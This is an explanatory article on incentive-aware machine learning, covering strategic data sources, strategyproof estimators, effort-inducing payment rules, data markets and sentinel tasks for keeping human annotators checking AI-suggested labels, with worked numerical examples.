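# Incentive-aware machine learning: training on data from self-interested people

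## Why people who supply data act strategically, and what a learner can do about it

Incentive-aware machine learning is the study of how to train models on data from people or organisations with interests of their own. Researchers in this field assume that people respond to the rules for collecting and using their data, so changing the rules changes the data. Standard methods treat a dataset as a sample that doesn't depend on those rules. The *learner* collects the data, sets the rules and trains the model. A *participant* is a person or organisation that supplies data. (Economists call them the "principal" and the "agent".) Some researchers use the field's name more narrowly. For example, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys only the case in which people alter the personal features that a model uses to evaluate them.

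### Five estimates of one number

Suppose a clothing chain wants to know how many coats one shop will sell next week. It pays five people £15 each for an estimate and averages their answers. The error has a standard deviation of 5 coats for someone who spends the afternoon going through past orders, and 10 for someone who just guesses. If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the averaged estimate is the sum of the five variances divided by 25. This is 5 when everyone does the work, 8 when one person guesses and 20 when all five guess.

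Now suppose a worker would pay £10 to avoid the afternoon's work. A careful estimator ends the day £5 ahead and a guesser £15 ahead. Raising the fee to £50 does not help, because the guesser collects it too. In this field, *effort* means work that makes the data more accurate, but that the worker would rather avoid and the learner cannot observe. In *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014) model a worker whose answer centres on the true value, with a variance that falls as effort rises. The worker picks the effort that maximises expected payment minus effort. The learner sees neither the effort nor the true value, so it cannot pay for accuracy directly. Their solution ties each worker's pay to the other workers' answers.

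People who aren't lazy may still misreport their results. Suppose all five do the work and arrive at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 28, which average 16. The person who arrived at 28 manages the shop and does not want to run out of coats. By writing 88 instead, the manager raises the average to 28. Something similar happened at the fashion chain Zara, whose demand forecasts drew on store managers' shipment requests. Managers often inflated those requests when popular items were scarce, as Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*.

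The same motive can arise among annotators whose comparisons of a model's outputs are used to train it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a theoretical result under which annotators can gain by misstating their preferences, given how the training method combines them. The result does not show how many annotators do this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists other problems with such feedback, including labellers who are inattentive or ideologically motivated, and the platform's own contracting, which affects who gets to label.

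Other people make false reports only for the money. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) studies a data market where contributors can collect fewer data points than the broker requested and invent the rest. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) deals with providers who split their data among several identities, or submit near-duplicates, to raise the scores that determine their pay.

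Sometimes people change the facts about themselves that the data record. Podimata's examples include loan applicants who open extra credit accounts and students who switch schools for a better class rank. The accounts and the rank are real, so nobody has lied, but they no longer indicate what they used to. Studying harder also changes a student's record, but it makes the student a better candidate, so a learner may want to encourage it. Such behaviour can start abruptly because, as *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) points out, a person makes the change when it is just barely worthwhile and doesn't when it falls just short.

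People can also refuse to take part. If the shop manager declines to answer, the average of the other four is 13, and the learner cannot tell from those four numbers that a 28 is missing. Yiling Chen (2017), in *Learning in Strategic Data Environments*, gives the example of people who may leave a sensitive medical condition out of a survey but share it for compensation.

Finally, participants may act now to change what the model does later. Some electricity companies pay households to cut consumption at peak times, and measure the cut against each household's past use. A household that normally uses 10 units can run everything for a week to push its baseline to 14, then drop to 9 and collect payment for saving 5 units when it has saved only 1. Ratliff, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *A Perspective on Incentive Design*, report that energy consumers have done this. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues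 (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, looked for similar behaviour among 750 people using a music player. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour in this way on real platforms.

These kinds of behaviour overlap (the inflated baseline is also a misleading report), and economists classify the problems differently, by what the learner cannot see. They call the problem *moral hazard* when the learner cannot see what participants do, and *adverse selection* when it cannot see what participants want or know. The clothing chain has both problems, because it does not know who did the afternoon's work or who needs the average to come out high.

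### Self-interest, random error and sabotage

More data reduces random error. Going from five careful estimators to 500 cuts the expected squared error of their average from 5 to 0.05. But if every estimator adds 10 coats for safety, the average is 10 too high whether there are five estimators or 500. More generally, Jordan (2025) argues in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* that uncertainty from other people's private knowledge does not tend to disappear as the sample grows, and that the remedy is a better economic mechanism.

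An adversary, at the other extreme, wants the model to fail and does not care how. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) places strategic behaviour between random and adversarial noise. A learner who gets the incentives right can obtain clean data from self-interested people, but no such incentives would give an adversary a reason to supply it.

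Preparing for a worst-case adversary anyway would be safe, but it makes the model less accurate. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) shows that adversarial training amounts to defending against an opponent with the worst of all possible goals. Real opponents usually want something specific. A seller on an online market, for example, wants a product to look better than it is and gains nothing from an error in the other direction. In the paper's experiments with a standard image classifier, adversarial training cut accuracy on untampered pictures from 93.1% to 79.8%. Training against the opponent's actual goals generally reduced accuracy less, though a learner who is wrong about those goals loses part of the protection. Every method that relies on self-interest needs a roughly correct idea of what the participants want, and some data sources really are malicious.

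### Three toolkits

Jordan describes mechanism design as the inverse of game theory. Game theory takes the rules of a game and predicts what self-interested players will do, while mechanism design starts from the outcome the designer wants and looks for rules that lead such players there. The chain might change how it pays, or it might keep the pay and replace the average with something harder to manipulate. But the designer has to know a lot. Lin (2025), in *Incentive Design in the Machine Learning Age*, singles out the standard assumptions that the learner understands the participants and their environment well enough to design optimally, and that participants respond in the way that is best for them. Cai and colleagues, for instance, assume that everyone knows how each worker's effort translates into accuracy.

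A learner can use Bayesian statistics to estimate what it cannot observe, such as who worked hard, who reported honestly and what the true answer was, and to describe how participants reason. Someone whose pay depends on a colleague's answer has to form a belief about what the colleague saw, and whether a payment rule produces honest answers can depend on that belief.

Optimal control deals with incentives that change over time. The *state* is what the learner knows now (say, its estimate of how many workers are being careful), the *control* is what it sets next (next week's bonus), and the *policy* is the rule for choosing the control based on the state. A generous bonus this week may be worth its cost if it builds lasting careful habits, and the Bellman equation expresses that trade-off. Ratliff and colleagues find that control theory and economics have nearly opposite gaps. Control theorists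 handle change over time well, but they often ignore whether people will take part or tell the truth, and they tend to assume that the designer has some reliable information that nobody can manipulate. Economists account for participation and truthfulness from the start, but mostly in situations that don't change.

*Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses all three. In each round, workers label a batch of yes-or-no tasks. A Bayesian algorithm estimates the true labels and each worker's probability of being right, without an answer key. The system pays workers according to how well their labels agree with the estimated truth, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, sets how strongly the next round's pay depends on that agreement. Combining these methods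 exposed a problem that researchers working in only one of the fields could overlook. Existing inference methods overestimated accuracy when the labels were poor, which would have led the payment algorithm to treat sloppy work as good. Hu and colleagues therefore developed a less biased inference method and proved that its estimates converge if most workers report truthfully.

### Basic terms

A *mechanism* is the announced rule that turns participants' data into a model, payments or decisions. Two examples are "average the five answers and pay £15 each" and "take the middle answer and pay nothing".

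An *equilibrium* (here a Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices, one for each participant, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. It need not be a good outcome. If the chain pays £15 to everyone whose answer matches a randomly chosen colleague's, it is an equilibrium for all five people to write "20" without looking anything up, because anyone who did the research and wrote a different number would lose the fee.

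In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, one side publicly commits to a choice and the other responds, so the leader plans with that response in mind. Suppose the chain will eventually learn the true demand, and it replaces the flat fee with a bonus for any estimate within 5 coats of it. If errors follow a normal distribution, a careful estimate wins the bonus about 68% of the time and a guess about 38%. Since care raises the chance by 30 percentage points, it is worth £10 of trouble once the bonus passes roughly £33, so the chain offers £34.

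A mechanism is *individually rational* if taking part leaves a participant no worse off in expectation than staying out. With the £34 bonus, a careful estimator expects to receive about £23 for £10 worth of effort. Careful estimators would therefore still take part if the chain charged a £13 entry fee, but not if it charged £14.

A mechanism is *strategyproof* if honesty is a best choice for each participant whatever the others do. It is *approximately strategyproof* if no participant can gain more than a stated small amount by lying. Averaging is not strategyproof, as the manager's 88 showed, but taking the median is. The median of the five honest answers is 14, and it stays at 14 whether the manager writes 28, 88 or a million. An answer below 14 can only move it further from 28. Strategyproofness is easy to achieve if the estimate doesn't have to be useful. For example, shipping 20 coats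 regardless of what anyone writes is strategyproof.

That is why papers on strategyproof rules also report an *approximation ratio*, which is the worst-case error of the mechanism divided by the best error possible with honest data. For the answers 10, 12, 14, 16 and 28, the squared distances to the average add up to 200 and those to the median add up to 220, so the ratio is 1.1. With three answers of 0 and two of 1, the ratio is 1.67, and it approaches 2 for large groups split almost evenly between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues give 2 as the upper limit for the median. When papers measure welfare instead of error, the ratio is the achieved welfare divided by the best possible welfare.

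A *prior* is a belief about an unknown quantity before seeing data, and a *posterior* is the belief afterwards. Say the learner thinks a new worker is as likely to be careful as to be guessing. Careful workers get yes-or-no questions right 90% of the time and guessers 50%. If the worker answers three test questions correctly, the posterior probability that they are careful is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) by Bayes' rule, or about 85%.

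A rule is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if honesty or compliance is a best choice on average, given the participant's beliefs and assuming the others are honest. Suppose the chain asks whether the shop will sell more than 15 coats. The odds are even beforehand, and each person's research independently points the right way 80% of the time. The chain pays each participant for agreeing with one colleague. If the colleague is honest, an honest answer matches with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and a false one with probability 0.32, so honesty is best. If the participant suspects that the colleague always writes "yes", the best answer is "yes" regardless of the research, so the rule is not strategyproof.

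*Regret* is the learner's total loss over time compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, or with what it could have achieved with full knowledge. If the best bonus would have earned the chain £50 a week, and the chain spent its first four weeks on a bonus that earned £30, its regret so far is £80. How fast regret grows matters most. Lin studies a learner who influences a participant by choosing what information to reveal, without knowing the participant's prior, and proves that regret over *T* rounds need only grow like log *T*. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 doubles log *T* but multiplies by ten √*T*, a common rate in learning problems. With strategic data, people would have behaved differently under a different rule, so what Podimata calls *Stackelberg regret* compares the learner's record with how the best fixed rule would have done once participants had responded to that rule.

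### Kinds of guarantee

The theorems in this field promise different things, and a single method may come with several of them.

- Incentives. A mechanism may be strategyproof, approximately strategyproof or Bayesian incentive compatible. Some are *group-strategyproof*, which extends the protection to coalitions: no group can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. Individual rationality is a separate promise, about whether people turn up.
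- Statistical accuracy. This can be an approximation ratio, a bound on the model's expected error, or a rate at which estimates of the workers' quality approach the truth.
- Cost. Cai and colleagues prove that their mechanism makes estimation error plus payments as low as if the learner could dictate everyone's effort and pay only what the effort cost. Other results keep the error as small as possible within a fixed budget.
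- Behaviour over time. A regret bound limits the total loss after any given number of rounds. A convergence result establishes that participants' actions, or the learner's estimates, eventually approach a target. Ratliff and colleagues note that control theorists typically prove results of this eventual kind, and that a system with many participants may take a long time to settle, if it settles at all.

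### Origins

The economist Leonid Hurwicz started mechanism design, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it further, according to the press release for the Nobel Prize they shared in 2007. *Three share Nobel prize* in The Irish Times reports that Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. Work on statistical data came later. In 2004 Javier Perote and Juan Perote-Peña looked for ways to fit a line through data points without giving anyone a reason to lie, and in 2010 Ofer Dekel and colleagues extended the question to machine learning more broadly. Drazen Prelec (2004) and Nolan Miller and colleagues (2005) worked out how to pay for honest answers that nobody can check. Control theorists had been studying incentives separately, as leader-follower games. The people in the early regression papers already had the right answers and wanted to skew the result. In 2014 Cai and colleagues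 studied people who do not care about the result and would rather not do the work.

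## Paying for effort by comparing each answer with an estimate from the others

Cai and colleagues set each worker's pay by comparing their answer with a *leave-one-out estimate*, which stands in for the truth that the learner never sees. The learner fits its model to the other workers' answers, predicts what this worker should have found, and pays less the further the worker's answer is from that prediction.

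### Deriving the payment

Let *y* be a worker's answer and σ(*e*)² its variance when the worker exerts effort *e*. More effort lowers σ, but with diminishing returns. Effort is measured in pounds, so a worker who exerts an effort of 2 would have paid £2 to avoid it.

The learner starts by working out what it would tell people to do if it could give orders. It picks the workers, questions and effort levels that minimise

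expected squared error + η × total effort,

where η is the amount of extra error the learner would accept to save £1. It then offers each worker

payment = *c* − *d* × (*y* − *ŷ*)²,

where *ŷ* is the leave-one-out estimate and *c* and *d* are constants, which can differ between workers.

A worker deciding how hard to try needs to know how large the squared gap will be on average. It has two parts:

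expected squared gap = σ(*e*)² + *g*.

The first part is the worker's own variance, and *g* is the expected squared error of the leave-one-out estimate. (Expanding the square also produces a term that multiplies the worker's error by the estimate's error. It averages zero because the errors are independent.) So the worker chooses *e* to maximise

*c* − *d* × (σ(*e*)² + *g*) − *e*.

At the best choice, a little more effort saves exactly as much in penalties as it costs, which means that −2*d*σ(*e*)σ′(*e*) = 1, where σ′ is the slope of σ. The learner already knows which effort it wants, so it can put that effort into the equation and solve for *d*:

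*d* = −1 / (2σ(*e*)σ′(*e*)).

The slope is negative, so *d* is positive. The constant *c* has no influence on effort and only determines whether the job is worth taking. The learner sets it so that the expected payment equals the effort:

*c* = *d* × (σ(*e*)² + *g*) + *e*.

The other workers' effort appears only in *g*, which this worker cannot change. Careless colleagues reduce this worker's pay by making the prediction noisier, but they don't change how much the worker gains from an extra hour of care. The same level of effort is therefore strictly best whatever the others do, which economists call a unique dominant strategy.

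No rule could cost the learner less than this one. People refuse a job that pays less than the cost of their effort, so any mechanism has to pay at least the total cost of the effort it obtains. No mechanism can therefore do better than a learner who could command effort and reimburse only its cost. This mechanism does equally well, leaving the workers with no surplus.

### Five workers, worked through

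Suppose five workers estimate the same number, each with variance 1/*e*, and the learner averages their answers and sets η at 0.01. Each worker adds 1/(25*e*) to the squared error of the average and 0.01*e* to the weighted cost, and the sum of the two is smallest at *e* = 2. The expected squared error is then 0.1 and the total effort is 10, so the learner's objective is 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2.

Since σ² is 1/*e*, its slope, 2σσ′, is −1/*e*², or −1/4 at the chosen effort, so *d* = 4. The worker's own variance is 1/2 and the average of the other four has variance 1/8, so *c* = 4 × (1/2 + 1/8) + 2 = 4.5. The expected payment is 4.5 − 2.5 = £2, which just covers the cost of the effort.

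*d* can be read as the learner's loss from one extra unit of a worker's variance. That unit adds 1/25 to the squared error, which the learner values at £4 when η = 0.01. The penalty charges the worker for this loss.

The table shows what one worker can expect, after subtracting the cost of effort.

| Worker's own effort | Net gain if the others exert 2 | Net gain if the others exert 1 |
|---|---|---|
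| 1 | −£1.00 | −£1.50 |
| 2 | £0.00 | −£0.50 |
| 3 | −£0.33 | −£0.83 |

An effort of 2 is best in both columns, but in the second column the worker would have been better off not taking part. The worker therefore needs beliefs about other people to decide whether to take part, but not to choose an effort level.

The payment can also be negative, meaning the worker owes the learner money. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gap is large enough for this to happen about 18% of the time. The theorem allows this because it is only about expected payments, but real workers might not accept it.

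A learner with a fixed budget can use the same formulas. With only £5 to spend, the learner would ask for an effort of 1 from each person, set *d* = 1 and *c* = 2.25, and accept a squared error of 0.2.

### What the guarantee depends on

The learner has to know how each worker's effort translates into accuracy, because both constants in the contract depend on this relationship. If it gets the relationship wrong, it overpays some workers and loses others. For example, if it offers the contract above to a more capable worker, whose variance is really 1/(4*e*), that worker does best with an effort of 1, earns £3 on average and keeps £2 after the cost of effort. Someone whose variance is 4/*e* would lose £4 even with the best choice of effort, so they turn the job down.

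The errors also have to be independent. If all five workers copy last year's sales figure, every gap is zero and each of them collects the full £4.50 for no work. The same could happen if they all used the same AI assistant. The workers could also agree to write "20". The theorem doesn't cover this, because workers in the model choose only how hard to try. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2019), which builds on the same model, states that sources cannot report arbitrary values. Once people can write whatever they like, "everyone writes 20" becomes an equilibrium, just as it was under the matching bonus in the previous section. Peer prediction, which pays for reports according to how they relate statistically to other people's, deals with cases where people can also choose what to report. The paper also cites extensions of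 the payment rule to sources that form coalitions, and to learners who have one trusted source to compare the others with.

The learner must have enough data to make an estimate after removing any one answer. Estimating a single number therefore requires at least two workers, and fitting a straight line, which takes two points, requires at least three. Cai and colleagues show that this requirement disappears if the true value at the test point eventually becomes known, because the learner can then treat that value as one more answer with no error.

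The expected error must also depend only on the questions and the variances. This holds for linear and polynomial regression but not for ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero and so has a bias that depends on the unknown truth. If the questions are fixed in advance, the learner can still use ridge regression by adding a term to the payment that cancels the bias on average.

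The first step, choosing the best workers, questions and effort levels, can be computationally hard because it includes a standard problem in the design of experiments that is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The learner can use an approximate solution instead, because the payment rule can induce any feasible plan. If an algorithm finds a plan that costs at most 10% more than the best one, the mechanism also costs at most 10% more. By contrast, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the classic auction rule that charges people for the costs they impose on others, can lose its incentive properties when the learner only approximates the optimum. If the questions are given and the learner only has to assign them to people, ordinary matching algorithms quickly find the best assignment for linear regression and similar methods.

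### When costs and quality are private

Knowing the curves is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet in a data market. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026) remove this condition in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, but they study a different problem, in which sellers cannot improve their data by trying harder. Each seller has a fixed cost per data point and a fixed variance *V*, and the buyer wants to find the seller who offers the most information for the money.

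A buyer who pays price *p* for each of *n* data points has a loss of β × *V*/*n* + *p* × *n*, where *V* is the variance of the seller's data and β is the importance of accuracy. Suppose first that the buyer knows the sellers' variances but not their costs. The buyer ranks sellers by *p* × *V*, the price per unit of information, and buys from the one with the lowest score. As in a second-price auction, the payment depends on the runner-up's score *s*. The winner receives *s*/*V* per data point and supplies √β × *V*/√*s* data points.

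For example, let β be 3,600. Seller A has a cost of £1 per data point and a variance of 4, and seller B has a cost of £3 and a variance of 3. If both bid their costs, their scores are 4 and 9. A wins, sells 80 data points at £2.25 each, and makes a profit of £100. A seller's own bid affects only whether it wins, so neither seller can gain by misstating its cost. The buyer's loss is 360, compared with 240 if it had known A's cost and paid only that.

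If the variances are also private, A can claim a variance of 2. It then still receives £180 in total but has to deliver only 40 data points, so its profit rises to £140. Claiming an even lower variance raises its profit further.

Hu and colleagues respond by having the buyer test the data after delivery. The buyer estimates the variance from the data and pays nothing if the estimate is higher than the seller claimed. If the test is perfect, a seller can do no better than to report both cost and quality honestly, whatever the others report. When the test is noisy, making it strict does harm, because comparing the claim directly with the sample variance would fail an honest seller about half the time. They therefore recommend a lenient test that rejects a claim only when the data clearly contradict it.

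They prove that sellers then have a nearly honest report that is close to optimal against any fixed reports from the others. The seller claims slightly worse quality than it has, as a safety margin, and asks a slightly higher price to cover the remaining risk of failing. Both adjustments shrink to zero as purchases grow, at a rate of about √(log *n*/*n*) when large testing errors are sufficiently rare. The most a seller could gain by reporting something else shrinks to zero in the same way. The result excludes sellers right at the upper limits of cost or variance. The buyer's extra loss relative to full information is then √(*s*₂/*s*₁) − 1, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two lowest honest scores, plus a term that also shrinks to zero. In the example this loss is 50%, all of it due to weak competition, so better testing would not reduce it.

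Hu and colleagues also ran a simulation with CIFAR-10H, a set of images that many people have labelled. The buyer wanted to know how often a classifier agrees with human judgement, and sellers differed in how many independent labels they supplied per image. Without a test, a seller did best by exaggerating as much as possible. With a lenient test, a seller did best by understating slightly, and with a strict test, by understating a lot. These results are computed best responses to honest rivals, so they don't show how real sellers would behave.

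The mechanism buys everything from one seller, which suits cases where a single number can describe quality. If sellers know about different parts of the problem, the buyer needs several of them, a case Hu and colleagues leave open. Sellers must also trust the buyer to run the test as announced, because in the main analysis a buyer who rejects the data keeps it without paying.

### When participants want the estimate too

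In the models so far, the people supplying data don't care about the result. But patients in a medical study may benefit from its findings, even if they dislike revealing their data. *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) studies people who benefit from the result and whom nobody pays. Each person chooses how much noise to add to a private value before sharing it. More precision (the inverse of the variance) reduces that person's privacy but improves a regression that benefits everyone. An accurate estimate is then a *public good*, and people are tempted to rely on others to supply precise data.

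Suppose precision costs £1 per unit, and each person values a one-unit reduction in the squared error of a shared average at £100, as the learner did in the five-worker example. When the learner weights answers by their precision, the variance of the average is one divided by the total precision. Each person then gains from buying more precision only while the total is below 10, so the total stops at 10 and the variance at 0.1, whether there are five people or five million. If the group could agree to count everyone's benefit, five people would supply a total precision of about 22, and 500 people would supply about 224.

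*Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear regression in general. If the cost of precision is linear, the estimate never converges to the truth, however many people contribute. If the cost rises faster than linearly, the estimate does converge, but its variance shrinks more slowly than the usual rate of 1/*n*. If costs in the example were quadratic, a thousand times as many people would cut the variance only tenfold, because each person contributes less when the sample is larger.

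Ioannidis and Loiseau measure the waste by the *price of stability*, which is the total cost to everyone in the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. When the cost of precision grows as its *k*-th power and people care about the summed variance of the coefficients, this ratio is at most *n* to the power 1/(*k* + 1). The bound is √*n* for linear costs and the cube root of *n* for quadratic ones. If a regression has two or more coefficients, there is also a worse equilibrium in which nobody contributes, because one person's data alone cannot identify the coefficients and so nobody has a reason to start. Apart from such equilibria, there is only one when costs are strictly convex.

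A better estimator helps little. Without strategic behaviour, generalized least squares, which gives precise data more weight, has the lowest variance of all linear unbiased methods. Ioannidis and Loiseau show that it keeps this advantage over a restricted class of alternatives when people choose their own precision. Roussillon and colleagues report that Gast, Ioannidis, Loiseau and Roussillon later found it can do worse than other linear unbiased methods, but only by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of people, so no linear unbiased method can restore the 1/*n* rate.

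Payments could restore the missing effort. If the five people in the example share a simple average, each person's own interest in the result has the same effect as a penalty of *d* = 4. A penalty that reflected everybody's interest would be *d* = 20, so a contract with *d* = 16 would make up the difference. Someone would have to fund the contract and know how much everyone values accuracy.

### When several buyers use the same sources

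Data can also be a public good for the buyers. A worker who researches an answer carefully for one company can sell the same answer to another with almost no extra work. Westenbroek and colleagues suppose that several buyers offer the same sources the kind of contract that Cai and colleagues devised. Each source then responds to the sum of the penalties, and every buyer gets data of the same quality, however much of the total payment it contributes.

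Buyers hold back on the fixed part of the payment, *c*, and let their rivals pay. They do the opposite with the penalty, *d*, because each contract depends on the other sources' answers. Suppose Ann and Bob both sell to companies X and Y. If X gets Ann to work harder, Y's leave-one-out prediction for Bob becomes more accurate. Bob's expected penalty from Y falls, so Y pays Bob more, and X can pay Bob less without losing him. X therefore rewards Ann's accuracy beyond its value to X, and Y does the same.

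In equilibrium, a buyer's penalty for one source equals the value it places on that source's accuracy plus a sum over all rivals and all other sources. Each term is the rival's penalty for the other source times the influence of the first source's variance on the prediction for the other. In the five-worker example, each buyer's own value is 4 and each influence is 1/16. If the buyers care about their own accuracy but not about beating one another, the equations give the following results.

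| Buyers | Efficient effort per worker | Equilibrium effort per worker | Extra total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.27 | 1% |
| 3 | 3.46 | 4.90 | 6% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.47 | no equilibrium | – |

With five buyers, each responds to the others' penalties by raising its own, so there is no equilibrium. If a source's effort has an upper limit, equilibria always exist, though they may differ in the amount of effort.

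Even when the buyers agree on how much effort to induce, nothing determines how they split the payment. With two buyers in the example, each worker must receive £3.27 on average, and any split is an equilibrium, including one where a single buyer pays everything. This is why Westenbroek and colleagues find either infinitely many equilibria or none when effort has no upper limit. They also prove that no equilibrium is efficient when all the buyers use linear regression.

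The loss can be far larger than in the table. In *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings*, Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2017) work through a case where two buyers each fit a line to the same two points. The market is efficient when the points are at opposite ends of the range, but as they move closer together, the ratio of the total cost to the lowest possible total cost grows without limit. The case is extreme, and it breaks the rule that the estimate must still be possible with one answer removed, since one point does not determine a line.

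These results apply to one form of contract, offered by buyers who know how their rivals will analyse the data, so a better contract for shared sources may exist. If each source sells to only one buyer, any equilibrium is unique and efficient for that division of sources, but the combined cost can be higher than with sharing. Two buyers who each hired five workers of their own would have a combined cost of 40, counting effort and the value of the remaining error. Sharing five workers lowers it to about 29, even with the excess effort.

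## Paying annotators who can copy an AI's answer

Many annotators are now shown a picture or a text with a label proposed by an AI, and their job is to correct the label if it is wrong. When the AI is nearly always right, an annotator can submit nearly perfect work by accepting every suggestion without checking any of them.

As an AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to keep a person checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might instead delay the new AI, let it work alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result and propose a way round the paradox.

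### Why paying for accuracy stops working

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's suggestion is wrong. The annotator chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches a wrong suggestion with probability *e*, at a cost of *e*²/2 pounds. (The theorems allow other curves, as long as each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and adds no more to the chance of catching an error.) The final answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the annotator misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *e*).

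If the learner pays *R* for each correct answer, the annotator maximises *R* × (1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2. The best choice is *e* = *R* × *p*, so an effort of 0.8 requires a reward of 0.8/*p*.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Expected pay with effort 0.8 | Expected pay with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | £16 | £15.84 | £15.20 |
| 0.01 | £80 | £79.84 | £79.20 |
| 0.001 | £800 | £799.84 | £799.20 |

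In every row, checking earns the annotator an extra 64p for 32p worth of effort. The rest of the money rewards answers the AI would have got right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that this happens with any payment linear in the number of correct answers, including payment based on random spot checks. To sustain a given effort from people who care only about their average pay, the learner must pay at least *C*/*p* per answer, where *C* depends on the effort.

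The theorem assumes that pay can never be negative. At an error rate of 0.001, a learner who paid 48p per answer and charged £800 for each mistake would also get an effort of 0.8. The annotator would earn 32p on average, exactly the cost of the effort. The contracts in the previous section could work this way if workers accepted the risk of owing money.

A bonus that rises steeply near perfect accuracy can make the cost grow much more slowly as the AI improves, but the cost still grows without limit. Let *x* be the share of correct answers. A little more effort raises *x* by only *p* times as much, so expected pay has to rise more steeply with *x* as the AI improves. The slope must be at least *C*/(1 − *x*), because the remaining error rate, 1 − *x*, is itself proportional to *p*. Adding up that slope gives a second theorem, that any rule based only on accuracy costs at least *C* × log(1/*p*).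 In the example *C* is 0.16, so the minimum is £0.48 at an error rate of 0.05, £0.74 at 0.01 and £1.11 at 0.001. The minimum rises faster for people who value each extra pound less than the last.

The proof requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. A learner who knows the error rate *p* can get below the logarithmic bound by paying for whole batches. At an error rate of 0.001, a bonus of about £977 for 1,000 answers with no mistakes makes 0.8 the annotator's best effort level and costs about £0.80 per answer on average. But the batch has to grow as the AI improves, and the learner has to verify all 1,000 answers before paying the bonus. With batches of 100, the cost would be £8 per answer.

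### Planting wrong suggestions

Yin and colleagues make annotators see AI errors often, without making the AI itself less accurate. With probability ρ, the learner turns an item into a *sentinel task*, an item whose right answer is already known and for which it deliberately shows a wrong suggestion. An annotator who corrects the suggestion earns a bonus *b*. Annotators cannot tell which items are sentinels, so they have to decide how carefully to check each item before knowing whether it offers a bonus.

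The annotator now maximises ρ × *b* × *e* − *e*²/2, so the best level of effort is ρ × *b*, which does not depend on the AI's error rate. With ρ = 0.1 and *b* = £8, effort is 0.8 whether the AI is wrong once in 20 times or once in 1,000. The average bonus is 0.1 × £8 × 0.8 = 64p per item. Checking earned the same amount in the table above, but there the annotator was also paid for the AI's own correct answers.

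Annotators' beliefs about the AI also matter less under sentinel pay. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time between projects. Workers who overrate the AI cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI then lowers total output. Under accuracy pay, an annotator who thinks the AI's error rate is half its true value will put in half the effort. Under sentinel pay, effort depends instead on the annotator's belief about ρ, which the learner can announce.

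With sentinels, the price of a checked answer stays constant as the AI's error rate falls, but the price of a caught mistake rises. Of 10,000 items, 9,000 are ordinary, and the bonuses cost £6,400 in total. At an error rate of 0.05, the annotators catch 360 real mistakes, at about £18 each. At 0.001, they catch about seven, at roughly £890 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much damage a mistake does.

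The alternative is to have people check only some cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Their best policy lets the AI decide the confident cases alone and gives people the uncertain ones. This saves the cost of motivating people where they add least, but nobody catches the AI's confident mistakes.

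### Estimating from imperfectly checked labels

Often the learner wants one number from the labels, such as the share of people who approve of a politician. It can start with the AI's label for every item and use the annotators' work to correct the total. Yin and colleagues average the following quantity over all items:

*f* + (*Y* − *f*) × *S* / ((1 − ρ) × π × *q*).

Here *f* is the AI's label and *Y* is the annotator's. *S* is 1 if the learner sent the item to an annotator as an ordinary task, and 0 otherwise. The learner sends the item out with probability π, and the annotator catches a wrong suggestion with probability *q*, which equals *e* in the example. Dividing by the three probabilities makes up for the corrections the learner never sees.

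Suppose the AI predicts that 5,500 of 10,000 people approve. It has wrongly counted 300 supporters as opponents and 100 opponents as supporters, so the true number is 5,700. The learner sends out half the items and makes a tenth of those sentinels, and the annotators' effort is 0.8. The learner then sees on average 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 36% of the corrections, which is 108 upwards and 36 downwards. Dividing the difference of 72 by 0.36 gives 200, and adding this to the AI's 5,500 gives 5,700.

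The estimate is right on average and approximately normally distributed in large samples, so a standard 95% confidence interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. Under further regularity conditions, the same holds for regression coefficients and other quantities that minimise a convex loss.

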